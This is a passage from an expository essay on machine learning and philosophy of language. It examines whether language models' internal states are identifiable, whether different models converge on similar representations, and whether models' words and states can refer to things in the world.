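By this measure the two contexts are near-synonyms in one model and unrelated in the other, even though the models' outputs are indistinguishable. Nearest neighbours can change too. If a third context has the state (0, 1), the nearest neighbour of (1, 1) is (1, 0) after the first stretch and (0, 1) after the second.

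Engineers could rescale the numbers in a real model's final internal state without changing its output. Many transformers multiply each of these numbers by a learned factor during the last normalization. Engineers could change those factors and adjust the unembedding matrix to compensate, provided that the model doesn't also use that matrix for its input embeddings.

Stretching is a special case of a more general change. For any invertible matrix *V*, replacing each state *h* with *Vh* and the unembedding matrix *W* with *WV*⁻¹ leaves the scores unchanged. The extent to which a model's output probabilities determine its states is called identifiability. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) restate a theorem that if two models with states of the same length always give the same probabilities, an invertible matrix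 converts one model's final states into the other's. The theorem requires the states and the token vectors to vary in every direction. This condition is easy to satisfy in a model like GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer numbers in a state.

Identical behaviour therefore guarantees that a linear probe for, say, hot versus cold works equally well on both models, since the probe's weights can compensate for the matrix. It doesn't guarantee the same distances or angles between states, or the same neighbours. The theorem covers only the final states, and extending it to earlier layers is an open problem.

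### When the outputs are only nearly the same

Separately trained models never assign exactly the same probabilities, so a practical version of the theorem would have to work for models whose probabilities are close. Nielsen and colleagues prove that closeness in KL divergence doesn't guarantee similar representations.

In their construction, all token vectors have the same length but point in different directions, and each context's state lies near the vector of its most likely next token. A second model uses the same directions but assigns them to the tokens in a different order, so each state lies near its token's new vector. The states for contexts that lead to "Paris" might lie between those for "Lyon" and "Rome" in the first model, and between those for "hot" and "seven" in the second. Making the token vectors longer pushes the probability of the top token towards 1 in both models,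 so their outputs become more alike, but their states remain as different as before.

| Length of token vectors | KL divergence | Linear similarity of states (maximum 1) | Stricter distance between outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 | 1.318 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 | 1.317 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 1.317 |

The two models disagree about which tokens are the runners-up, but KL divergence gives almost no weight to these unlikely tokens.

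The stricter distance in the last column measures how much the differences between the models' log probabilities vary across inputs and tokens, so an unlikely token can count as much as a likely one. Nielsen and colleagues prove that if this distance is at most ε, a measure of the dissimilarity between the states is at most 2*M*ε, where *M* is how many numbers a state contains. Similar behaviour does then guarantee similar states, but only for models that are extremely close by this distance. The dissimilarity can't exceed 1, so for states as long as Muse Glimmer's the theorem is informative only when ε is below 1/13,312.

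The researchers also trained image classifiers whose states had just two numbers. In one training run, the states for trucks lay between those for cars and ships, and in another between those for cars and horses, although the test losses were almost equal (1.19 and 1.18). The KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, so their outputs differed too, and the example doesn't show that models with nearly equal outputs can have different states. Two numbers also leave little room to arrange the classes in other ways. In simulated tasks, wider networks learned closer distributions and more similar states, which is some reason to expect the states of large models to be more similar than the theorem guarantees.

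### How training can choose among equivalent states

Training may favour some of the internal states that are consistent with a model's behaviour over others. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Plato to Aristotle* using linear autoencoders, which compress data with one matrix and reconstruct it with another. As in the example above, stretching the compressed data and shrinking the second matrix to match doesn't change the reconstruction.

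With ordinary gradient descent and no penalty on large weights, the random initial weights determined the stretch. None of 48 pairs of training runs agreed closely on neighbours or distances, however much data the researchers used. When they added such a penalty, called weight decay, agreement became reliable from 4,096 training examples onwards. In the example with two numbers, stretching one from 1 to 10 raises its square from 1 to 100, while shrinking the other from 1 to 0.1 lowers its square by only 0.99, so weight decay favours a balanced version.

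It is harder to predict whether neural networks with many layers will end up with similar states, so this has to be tested. Shi and colleagues, for example, trained image classifiers without weight decay and expected that they would not reliably agree on which images were neighbours, but all 96 pairs of runs on 250,000 images agreed.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks converge towards a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if one learns from text and another from images. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's view that the things people perceive are shadows of an underlying reality. A photograph of a cat on a sofa and the caption "a cat on a sofa" both come from the same scene, so a good model of either images or text should reflect that scene.

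To test whether different models represent the same meaning in the same way, researchers gave pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. The models' internal states can't be compared directly, so the researchers compared which items had similar states within each model. Suppose the ten pictures nearest to a cat photograph in the vision model include three whose captions are among the ten nearest to the cat caption in the language model. The overlap for this pair is 0.3, and the average over all pairs is the models' score. With 1,024 pairs, the score expected by chance is about 0.01. The overlap tended to be larger for more capable models.

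*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) questions what this evidence supports, arguing that the hypothesis can't be assessed until its supporters specify what they are comparing and which differences they disregard. If any linear transformation is allowed, agreement can be trivial. For example, when 1,024 inputs have linearly independent vectors in one model, some linear map sends them exactly to any 1,024 vectors in another, whether or not the models have anything in common. But models with different widths and training goals are unlikely to agree if no stretching is allowed.

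### Correcting for chance

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a widely used alternative to neighbour overlap. Researchers make a table for each model of the similarities between every two inputs, centre both tables, and compute the cosine between them. The score is 1 if one centred table is a multiple of the other. CKA is a global measure because it uses all the similarities, while neighbour overlap is local.

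Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (February 2026) that CKA can rise with model size even if the models have nothing in common. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so two unrelated models can produce tables that look alike, with large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. Deeper models also tend to score higher because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score.

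To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and recomputed the highest score each time. They used the level that only about 5% of shuffles exceeded as a threshold:

calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or 0 if this is negative

For example, calibrating a score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 gives 0.17. The researchers applied this to 204 pairs, each matching one of 12 language models with one of 17 vision models. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the vision models, but the distances between those neighbours were not more similar. The researchers therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks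 converge on local neighbourhoods.

### Neighbours, trees and distances

CKA and neighbour overlap differ in two ways. CKA is global and depends on the sizes of the similarities, while neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which inputs are nearest. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separates these two differences.

The researchers used the minimum spanning tree as a global measure that ignores exact distances. This tree is the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs. They counted the links that two models' trees shared. After calibration, the overlap exceeded chance for all 204 pairs of models and generally grew with model size, as neighbour overlap did.

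They then gave less weight to a shared neighbour or cable if the two models disagreed about its length. At a moderate setting, where a 10% difference in length reduced the weight to about 0.39, average agreement fell to 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for trees. At a setting ten times as strict, it fell below 6% for both. Stricter settings necessarily lower the scores, but they also flattened the increase in agreement with model size, which is more informative. This suggests that models converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, but much less on exact distances.

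### The October reply

Shi and colleagues responded to both studies in October. They agree that shuffling provides a fair baseline for a given pair of layers, but the baseline for CKA differs between layers, and the threshold for the highest score follows the largest baseline. If that baseline grows faster than the score, calibration can remove a real trend. They measured the correlation between CKA and language-model size in four families:

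| Family | Before calibration | After calibrating the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families when the comparison used fixed layers instead, either halfway through the networks or at the end. Global convergence therefore remains an open question. The evidence for it is also limited, because the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA comparisons each include only three model sizes.

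The spanning trees provide less independent support than they seem to. Every tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those that two models shared. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but there wasn't enough evidence to establish that this agreement grows with model size.

Even neighbour overlap is sensitive to small choices of method. For BLOOMZ at mid depth, the correlation between overlap and model size was 0.84 when the researchers clipped extreme values before comparing the vectors, as Huh and colleagues had done, and −0.92 when they skipped this step.

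Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of inputs. Koepke and colleagues found that it falls sharply in larger collections. Shi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to scale, because the ten nearest of 16,384 pictures are much closer matches than the ten nearest of 256. In their test, overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 pictures, but it rose relative to chance, from about twice the chance level to about 14 times.

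Their comparison of copies of one Pythia model, trained from different random starting points, is more relevant to whether two language models represent texts alike. Each doubling of the collection reduced neighbour overlap by about a third between vision and language models, by 14% between two vision models, and by less than 1% between the Pythia copies. The copies agree on fine distinctions as well as coarse ones, though they share an architecture.

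### Translating between models without a dictionary

If two models arrange texts in similar ways, we should be able to match their states without knowing which ones come from the same text. Suppose one model places three texts at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and another places the same texts at 10, 12 and 16. The gaps are 1 and 2 in the first model and 2 and 4 in the second, so the only linear rule that turns the first arrangement into the second is to double each position and add 10.

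*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents vec2vec, a method that does this for text-embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors for search and comparison. An adapter converts a vector from the first model into a shared format, a common network processes the result, and a second adapter converts it into the other model's format. The system is trained mainly so that a vector translated into the other format and back matches the original, and so that translated vectors are indistinguishable from those the other model produces.

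Neither goal guarantees a correct translation. A translator that swaps "hot" and "cold" in both directions passes the round-trip test. It can also pass the second test if the arrangement of texts is symmetrical enough. For example, if the three texts above were at 0, 1 and 2, reversing their order would fit just as well as keeping it. The method can work only because real texts are arranged asymmetrically, packed more closely in some places than in others.

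*mini-vec2vec* (2025) replaces the neural networks with linear transformations. This fits the identifiability theorem, under which models with the same outputs differ by a linear map, although embedding models don't have identical outputs. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) pursues the same aim across different kinds of data.

This work tests shared structure more strictly than neighbour overlap does, because nobody supplies the matching pairs. But developers train text-embedding models to put similar texts close together, so agreement between them is less surprising than agreement between models trained only to predict the next token.

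### Can two minds share a meaning?

Philosophers debated how to compare the states of different systems long before large language models existed. On holistic theories of meaning, a state's content depends on its relations to all the other states in the same system. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that no two systems would then share any content. Suppose Anna and Ben have the same beliefs, except that Anna also believes that John has three cats. Her "cat" state has a relation that Ben's lacks, so its content is different. "Purr" is related to "cat", so its content differs too, as does the content of every other state. Anna and Ben couldn't disagree about cats, because they would be thinking about different things.

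One response is to require only that contents be similar, not identical. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed a version called state-space semantics, in which a concept is a position in the space of a network's activations. Two people have similar concepts if the positions are similar. Fodor and Lepore replied that positions can be compared only if the two spaces have the same axes. An axis in Anna's brain would have to stand for the same property as an axis in Ben's, which is the kind of shared content the theory was supposed to explain.

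Churchland answered in 1998 that the similarity depends on the distances between positions, not on the axes. Turning a map upside down doesn't change how far apart the towns are. In the same way, "cat" can be near "dog" and far from "lorry" in two brains that use entirely different neurons.

Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, compared small networks that had learned to sort inputs into categories. They recorded each network's activations for the same inputs, calculated the distance between every two activations, and checked how well these distances correlated across networks. If the distances between three pairs of colours are 1, 2 and 3 in one network and 2, 4 and 6 in another, they correlate perfectly. By this measure, the networks' activations were similar even when the networks received the inputs in different encodings. A longer article in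 2000 reported the same for networks with different numbers of hidden units.

Neuroscientists use a closely related method, representational similarity analysis. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that its scores can mislead researchers about how the compared systems work.

### What the new evidence supports

The studies of large models support Churchland's general strategy better than his choice of distances. Models share some structure without sharing axes, and the strongest evidence is for agreement on neighbours. Agreement on distances is weaker. The stretching example also makes distances a doubtful basis for content, because two models with identical outputs can have very different distances between their states. Churchland's criterion could therefore give those states different contents.

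Fodor and Lepore's argument remains strong against the claim that states in different models have identical contents. No study has found two separately trained models with exactly the same relations among their states. Churchland's view requires only similar structure. But similarity of structure, like closeness within one model, isn't transitive, so it doesn't sort the states of different models into classes whose members share a meaning.

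Their complaint about presupposing shared content also applies to most of the experiments. Laakso and Cottrell knew which activations in two networks came from the same input, and Huh and colleagues knew which caption belonged to which picture. These experiments match states by their causes outside the network before comparing structure. Translation without paired data is the best answer to the complaint, because it has to match states by their structure alone.

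A match between two models doesn't establish what either represents. They could agree because they learned the same mistakes from the same web pages. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that, without a criterion for what determines a state's content, proponents of the Platonic hypothesis risk mistaking spurious correlation for representation. Churchland's account also requires what Townsend (2023) describes as a correspondence between the relations among states and the organization of what they represent.

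### Words as names for shared variables

AI alignment theorists John Wentworth and David Lorell suggest a way for two agents to share some meanings without sharing all their beliefs. They note that a child may need only one or two examples to learn a word like "cow", even though there are an enormous number of ways to sort visual experiences into two groups. They conclude that the child has already found a small number of hidden patterns, called latent variables, and only has to learn which one the word names.

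For communication to work, the speaker's variable also has to match the listener's. They prove that two agents' variables match under three conditions:

- Both agents expect the same distribution of observations.
- Once an agent knows the variable, the parts of an observation provide no further information about each other.
- An agent can still work out the variable if any one part of the observation is missing.

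A flower's species roughly fits the last two conditions. Petal length predicts petal width across species but much less within a single species, and either measurement is a good clue to the species.

The reasoning is easiest to follow when observations have two parts. Anna can work out her variable from either part alone. Given Ben's variable, the two parts are independent, so the values Anna works out from them are independent too. Those values must always agree, which is possible only if neither varies. Ben's variable therefore determines Anna's, and the same argument shows that Anna's determines Ben's.

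Wentworth and Lorell tested this by running a clustering program twice, from different starting points, on four measurements from each of about 150 irises. The cluster labels from the two runs matched well but not perfectly. Each run's labels contained about 1.57 bits of information, and knowing the label from one run left about 0.22 bits of uncertainty about the label from the other.

If words name such variables, Anna's belief about John's cats needn't affect what she means by "cat", as long as the belief doesn't change the variable. This account avoids Fodor and Lepore's conclusion by rejecting the premise that every relation contributes to content. The iris test gives the account little support, though, because both runs used the same program, flowers and measurements. Wentworth and Lorell also don't yet know how to extend the theorem to agents whose expectations differ slightly, as any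 two language models' expectations do.

A more fundamental objection is that the variables may depend on the learner as well as the world. Someone who was once attacked by a squirrel may sort animals by perceived threat in a way other people don't. A neural network learns differently from a person and could rely on variables with no human counterpart. A theory of meaning that covers only matching variables would then leave out part of what the network represents, possibly the part that explains its answer. Wentworth accepts that AI systems may use such concepts, but he expects researchers will have to understand the shareable ones first.

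## Do a model's internal states refer to things outside text?

Two language models could represent how "cat" relates to other words in exactly the same way without either having any connection to cats. But "John has a cat" is true only if a particular man owns a particular kind of animal, so a truth-conditional theory has to link "John" to that man and "cat" to cats. This link between an expression and a thing in the world is called reference. A model's written words might refer to things even if its internal states don't, so the two cases need separate arguments.

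### The octopus and the coconut

In 2020 Bender and Koller used a thought experiment to argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning. Two English speakers live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that has never seen either island taps the cable. It knows no English but is extremely good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how each person will reply. Then it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them.

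The octopus handles small talk well, but one day the other person writes that a bear is chasing her and asks what to do with the sticks she has. The octopus knows which words tend to go with "bear" and "sticks", but it has never encountered a bear or a stick. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) summarizes a simpler version, in which the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a set of objects, even though it uses the word "coconut" well, because it doesn't know what that word or the words that occur with it refer to.

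The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and what speakers intend to communicate, which is about something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. Nobody can learn how form relates to something else from form alone.

It follows that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning. The bear example is a poor test of this conclusion because the web contains plenty of advice about bears. The coconut example is a better test because it requires a link between words and an object.

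### Swapping the referents

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a more general argument in 1981. It implies that knowing every relation between sentences isn't enough to work out what the words refer to.

Take a rule π that swaps John with the Eiffel Tower and leaves everything else as it is, and consider only worlds in which both exist. Then reinterpret the language:

new referent of a name = π(old referent)

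new *F* is true of π(*x*) in world *w* exactly when old *F* is true of *x* in *w*

"John" now refers to the Eiffel Tower, and "has a cat" is true of the tower in exactly the worlds where John has a cat. "John has a cat" is therefore true in the same worlds as before. Every other sentence is also true in the same worlds as before, so all entailments stay the same.

Unlike reinterpreting "cat" to mean "dog", this swap leaves the sentence's truth conditions unchanged. Even if a researcher could read from a model's states the exact set of worlds in which each sentence is true, they couldn't tell from those sets whether "John" refers to the man or the tower.

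In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) similarly imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the same syntax as English but a very different interpretation. They argue that a model trained on this community's text would plausibly learn the same weights and produce the same outputs as one trained on English. This assumes that both communities write the same text. An arbitrary reinterpretation doesn't guarantee that, but Putnam's swap does for speakers who choose sentences only by whether they are true, because it keeps each sentence true in the same worlds.

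However, the swap applies to people too. It preserves every relation between Anna's sentences about John, yet few would conclude that she might be talking about the Eiffel Tower. Her causal contact with John, the history of his name, or the function of her brain states could rule that out. Much of the dispute about language models is over whether they have any of these links.

### Meaning from relations between concepts

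Piantadosi and Hill reject the assumption that words get their meaning from reference. "Justice" is meaningful without an obvious referent, and people understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists. Postage stamps exist, but they could be made of glass, or intelligent ants could use pheromones as stamps. Roughly, something is a stamp if people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. According to conceptual role theory, the meaning of "stamp" consists of its relations to other concepts, such as payment, letters and delivery.

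Whether a model has meanings then depends on how its internal states relate to each other. Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can reveal the right relations because human concepts shaped the text, just as the moon's movements can reveal gravity. They also cite Packard and colleagues, who showed in 1980 that researchers can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a many-dimensional system from measurements of a single quantity over time. The comparison makes it plausible that text contains more information than it seems to, but not that any given model has recovered that information.

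Conceptual role distinguishes "Hesperus" from "Phosphorus", which sets of possible worlds can't do. It is less helpful for "John has a cat". Piantadosi and Hill consider reference an optional part of a word's role, but it is surely relevant to "cat". They also suggest that someone whose concepts are related in the right way can determine what a word refers to.

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) use Putnam's Twin Earth as a counterexample to the idea that inferences determine reference. Twin Earth is just like Earth except that its rivers contain a chemical called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knows any chemistry, people on both planets draw the same inferences from "water", but their words refer to different liquids.

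Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that relations between symbols are enough to fix the meaning of even a word like "and". An AND gate outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The numbers could stand for true and false or for high and low voltage, so the pattern alone doesn't make the gate a device for reasoning. And if 1 stands for false and 0 for true, the same gate computes "or", because its output is false only when both inputs are false. People mostly assert what they believe to be true, which might help a learner work out which value is which, but this is a fact about speakers rather than about how the symbols relate to each other.

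### Inferences instead of referents

The philosopher Robert Brandom explains reference in terms of the inferences that a community accepts. Many of these inferences are "material", meaning that they depend on what the words mean and not on logical form. For example, "This is a fruit" follows from "This is an apple" without a further premise that all apples are fruit. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) apply Brandom's view to language models and argue that models learn such inferences directly from patterns in text.

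On this account, two names count as having the same referent if people may substitute either for the other in sentences like "Hesperus is a planet", as they may with "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus". Nobody has to compare either name with Venus. Putnam's swap is not an objection to this account, because the account doesn't depend on words getting their meaning from the objects they refer to.

Brandom's own version, strong inferentialism, also includes circumstances outside language. For example, seeing a cat can entitle someone to say "That's a cat". A stricter version, hyper-inferentialism, excludes perception. Arai and Tsugawa concede that text-only models may fit only the stricter version, but they don't consider this a problem for their analysis. It is a problem if the question is about reference, because perception helps connect "cat" with cats in Brandom's account.

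They also reject truth-conditional theories of what models write, because they find it counterintuitive that models produce meaningless text, as these theories would imply. But Bender and Koller defend much the same conclusion, so calling it counterintuitive doesn't refute them.

### What similarity of structure can narrow down

Suppose a model's states for three towns are 4, 7 and 10 units apart, and the towns are 40, 70 and 100 kilometres apart. This match alone is not enough to link each state to a town. The mathematician Max Newman objected to arguments from shared structure in 1928. If one may choose any relation, any collection of the right size can have any structure. Even if only physical distance counts, three stones 4, 7 and 10 metres apart match the states just as well as the towns do.

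Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, replies that a match between a model's states and things outside text isn't trivial when the measure of distance within the model is fixed in advance, as it is when researchers use the cosine. Fixing the measure limits the choice of relations within the model, but the cosine is a doubtful standard because two models with identical outputs can have different angles between their states. Researchers also still have to choose which outside things are candidates for the match. When they match words with pictures, they have already excluded other candidates, such as stones.

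When the set of candidates is limited, similar structure can reveal much about which items in two systems correspond. Søgaard points out that researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries by matching word vectors without any example translations, and have linked language models to image models and brain recordings. He argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only syntax or inferential relations. The dictionaries are weak evidence that models have learned more, since a match between "cat" and "Katze" could come from similar inferential relations in English and German. The images are better evidence, but they are still representations of cats. Søgaard therefore distinguishes weak reference, to another representation of the world, from strong reference, to the world itself, and claims empirical support only for the weak kind.

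*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise argues that a correspondence isn't enough by itself for a model to represent the world, but considers it a real possibility that text-only models do. The paper uses a stricter condition from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. The system has to be sensitive to the relations between its states, these relations have to match relations between things that matter to its task, and the match has to explain the system's success.

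In the example, changing the distances between the states should change the model's answers about which town is nearer, and its answers should normally be right because the distances match the map. The stones fail this condition because they have nothing to do with the model's success, whereas the towns contribute to it through text written by people who knew how far apart they are. Goldstein and Levinstein use both structural matches and the information that probes find to argue that a model's activations themselves refer and have truth conditions. Shea's condition makes that conclusion more plausible, but the towns meet the condition only because of where the text came from.

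### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen focus on where text comes from. Suppose ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke texts the same sentence to a friend after reading it in a very short article. Luke is wrong, because Gödel proved this, but he has still referred to Peano, while the ants haven't referred to anyone.

Luke has never met Peano, and the only substantive thing he believes about Peano is true of someone else. When Luke uses the name, it still refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. A model trained on the same article also receives a name with this history. The argument that form can't determine reference therefore leaves out the fact that the training text consists of words people have already used to refer to things.

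The question then is whether a model belongs to the speech community. Mandelkern and Linzen leave this open and don't claim to prove that models' words refer. They imagine Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen for contact, and who learns to write normal messages. They expect most people to accept that he can refer to Peano. But Izzy is human, so people may be assuming that he has a mind that can intend to refer.

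Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider such an intention essential. They cite Kripke, who said that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. In another of their examples, Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else takes her to mean the cricket bat, but what she said still seems false, so her intention apparently affects what her word refers to.

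They argue that a model can't have such intentions, partly because "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. But only the vector from the embedding matrix stays the same. In later layers, the state at "bat" after "Are there any mammals that can fly?" can differ from the state at the same word in a text about cricket. Researchers could test whether this difference affects the rest of the answer, as they did by swapping "spider" and "ant". Such a state might do part of what an intention does for Sita, though it wouldn't explain how the model's word came to be about animals.

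Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose that a system can refer, even without intentions, to the main causal source of a body of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that causal relations are everywhere, and an effect doesn't represent everything that caused it. This objection is a serious problem for extending the causal account from a model's words to its internal states.

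### Meaningful outputs without meaningful states

The words a model writes may be able to refer even if its internal states have no content of their own. Grindrod defends this view using two theories of language. The first, from Gareth Evans, distinguishes producers of a naming practice from consumers. Producers can interact with the named thing and add new information about it. Consumers rely on information that others have passed on, as everyone alive today does with Aristotle. A language model would be a consumer of every name it uses. Evans required speakers to intend to take part in the practice, but Grindrod drops this requirement.

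The second theory, Ruth Millikan's, holds that a word or type of sentence survives because it does something useful for both speakers and hearers. Declarative sentences, for example, help speakers give hearers true beliefs. A particular use has its function because of this history, even if the speaker has no relevant mental state at the time. Grindrod argues that a model's words are part of that history, unlike the ants' marks, because the model has learned the factors that explain why people use them. He denies this of a program that only picks the word most likely to follow the previous one. But such a program also reflects how people have used words, though far more crudely, so the boundary isn't sharp.

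Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, also defend the idea that a model's text can inherit meaning from human text, even when the text is new. But they point out that this idea has difficulty with examples in which a model uses a new name to refer to a new thing, because the name has no earlier use from which to inherit its reference. If models had beliefs, desires and intentions, these could explain how the new names refer, but accepting that explanation would mean giving up the idea that models only pass on what people have written.

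### What training selected the states to do

According to teleosemantics, the content of a state, like that of a word, depends on what it was selected to do. A frog's brain evolved to help it catch flies, so when the frog shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt, its brain has misrepresented the dirt as a fly. The state can be wrong only because it has a function. On this theory, whether a model's state means "John has a cat" or "John has or used to have a cat" depends on which reading explains why training produced the state.

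Language models also go through a kind of selection, because training adjusts their weights to improve their predictions. But Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that predicting words is a task within language, so training for it doesn't give a model's internal states a function that involves the world. Grindrod agrees about this first stage of training, pointing out that a model could learn to predict an artificial language whose expressions don't refer to anything.

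*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, argues that training can select internal states that track the world whenever standards from outside language affect the training objective. Such standards can come from fine-tuning a model (training it further) on whether its answers are factually correct, or from tasks contained in the text itself. For instance, a model that learns to predict records of tic-tac-toe games may also learn which moves are legal.

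Grindrod finds it odd that fine-tuning could determine whether a model's internal states have content, since most of the model's abilities come from earlier training. But this is a weak objection to a theory on which a state's function depends on its history, because a small change in what training rewards could change that function even if it hardly affects how well the model writes.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that the states of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together. It accepts that fine-tuning matters, but argues that fine-tuning redirects these states towards human beliefs, as expressed in texts and annotators' judgements, rather than towards the world. It also argues that a system can understand without its states being directed at the world.

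Suppose most texts and most annotators claim that bats are blind, which is false. An internal state that leads the model to write "Bats are blind" is then right about which words go together and about what people believe, but wrong about bats. Both kinds of training reward this state, so it is natural to conclude that its function has to do with words or beliefs.

That conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, however. The frog's visual cells respond to small dark moving shapes, yet many philosophers say they represent flies, because catching flies is what helped frogs survive. Similarly, one could argue that a model's states for bats represent the animals, since those states help it predict text mainly because most of what people write about bats is true. Teleosemantics needs a way to decide whether such states represent the text or the things it describes, just as it has long needed a way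 to decide whether the frog's cells represent shapes or flies. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) uses small language models as "laboratory organisms" to study how training selects representations. Such experiments can show which states training favours, but not which of these things the states represent.

### Five positions and a sixth

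Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes about what models can do to deeper disagreements about language and cognition. For meaning in particular, Søgaard distinguishes five positions:

- Models have only syntax. He attributes this to John Searle and to Bender and Koller.
- Models have inferential meaning, which consists of relations between pieces of text, but their words don't refer. This is how he classifies Piantadosi and Hill.
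- Models also have reference, because the structure of their states resembles that of the world. He defended this view in earlier work.
- Models also have reference, but because of the history of the words they learn from. Mandelkern and Linzen are in this group.
- Models have inferential meaning, but only chatbots trained with human feedback have reference. He attributes this to Butlin and to Coelho Mollo and Millière.

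He thinks the first two positions are closer than they seem. Models are too small to memorize all their training text and can handle new sentences, so they must have learned inferential relations, whether or not one calls these syntax.

Søgaard argues against the fifth position by imagining a model that already works so well as a chatbot that fine-tuning doesn't change any of its weights. The original and fine-tuned models are then identical, but the position implies that only the fine-tuned model's words refer. If people copied both models, whether a copy's words refer would depend on which file it came from, which he finds absurd.

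But theories based on history predict that identical things can have different referents. The ants' sentence can have the same shape as a sentence Luke writes, and speakers on Earth and Twin Earth can have the same thoughts about "water" while referring to different liquids. Søgaard's objection would therefore also count against the fourth position, part of which he accepts.

His other, stronger objection to the fourth position is that if a causal connection to text were enough, a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would count as understanding language. Grindrod's version of the position avoids this by requiring that a word's history help explain why the model produces it.

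Søgaard himself takes a sixth position, that both plain language models and chatbots have inferential meaning and reference, and that reference can depend on internal structure as well as external history. He suggests that structure is the more natural basis for colour words and history for names. This division is sensible, but it doesn't explain what happens when the two conflict. The information Luke associates with "Peano" fits Gödel, while the history of the name leads to Peano. History seems to determine the reference of names, and Twin Earth suggests that it also does so for a word like "water", so structure may matter less than history. Søgaard calls his reasons for preferring history to structure "not strong" and describes the sixth position as more agnostic than the others.

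### Images, tools and feedback

Many current models also process images, which give them a shorter causal route to things than text does. John's cat helps to cause any photograph of it. Putnam's swap preserves every relation between sentences, but it doesn't make the Eiffel Tower the cause of a photograph of John. On Evans's theory, a model that could recognize John's cat in new photographs and report what it was doing would come closer to being a producer, because it could add information that no person had written down. Arai and Tsugawa think that models that process images could fit Brandom's strong inferentialism.

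Hattiangadi and Schoubye would probably not be persuaded. They point out that a transformer processes numbers in the same way whether they encode words, proteins or the brain activity of a fish, and has no information about which. The same applies to images, which also reach the network as numbers. But nerve signals from the eye don't come with labels either, so if the lack of labels ruled out reference, it would also cast doubt on whether human perception refers to things.

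Tools can connect a model to present facts. If a model looks up whether John has registered a cat, the answer depends on today's register, not on what people wrote before training ended. On the causal account, the lookup adds another link between the model and the world. On teleosemantics, the lookup matters only if training selected the model's states for using such answers correctly.

Feedback can change that function, but what it selects for depends on who or what provides it. Annotators reward answers they believe, including false ones. When a program tests the code a model has written, the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of whether the code works. Such tests are a clearer case of a standard from outside language, but they concern what programs do, so they don't give the states for "cat" a new function. Training a model to answer questions about photographs of cats could give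 them one, although if people supply the correct answers, the training again rewards agreement with what those people believe.
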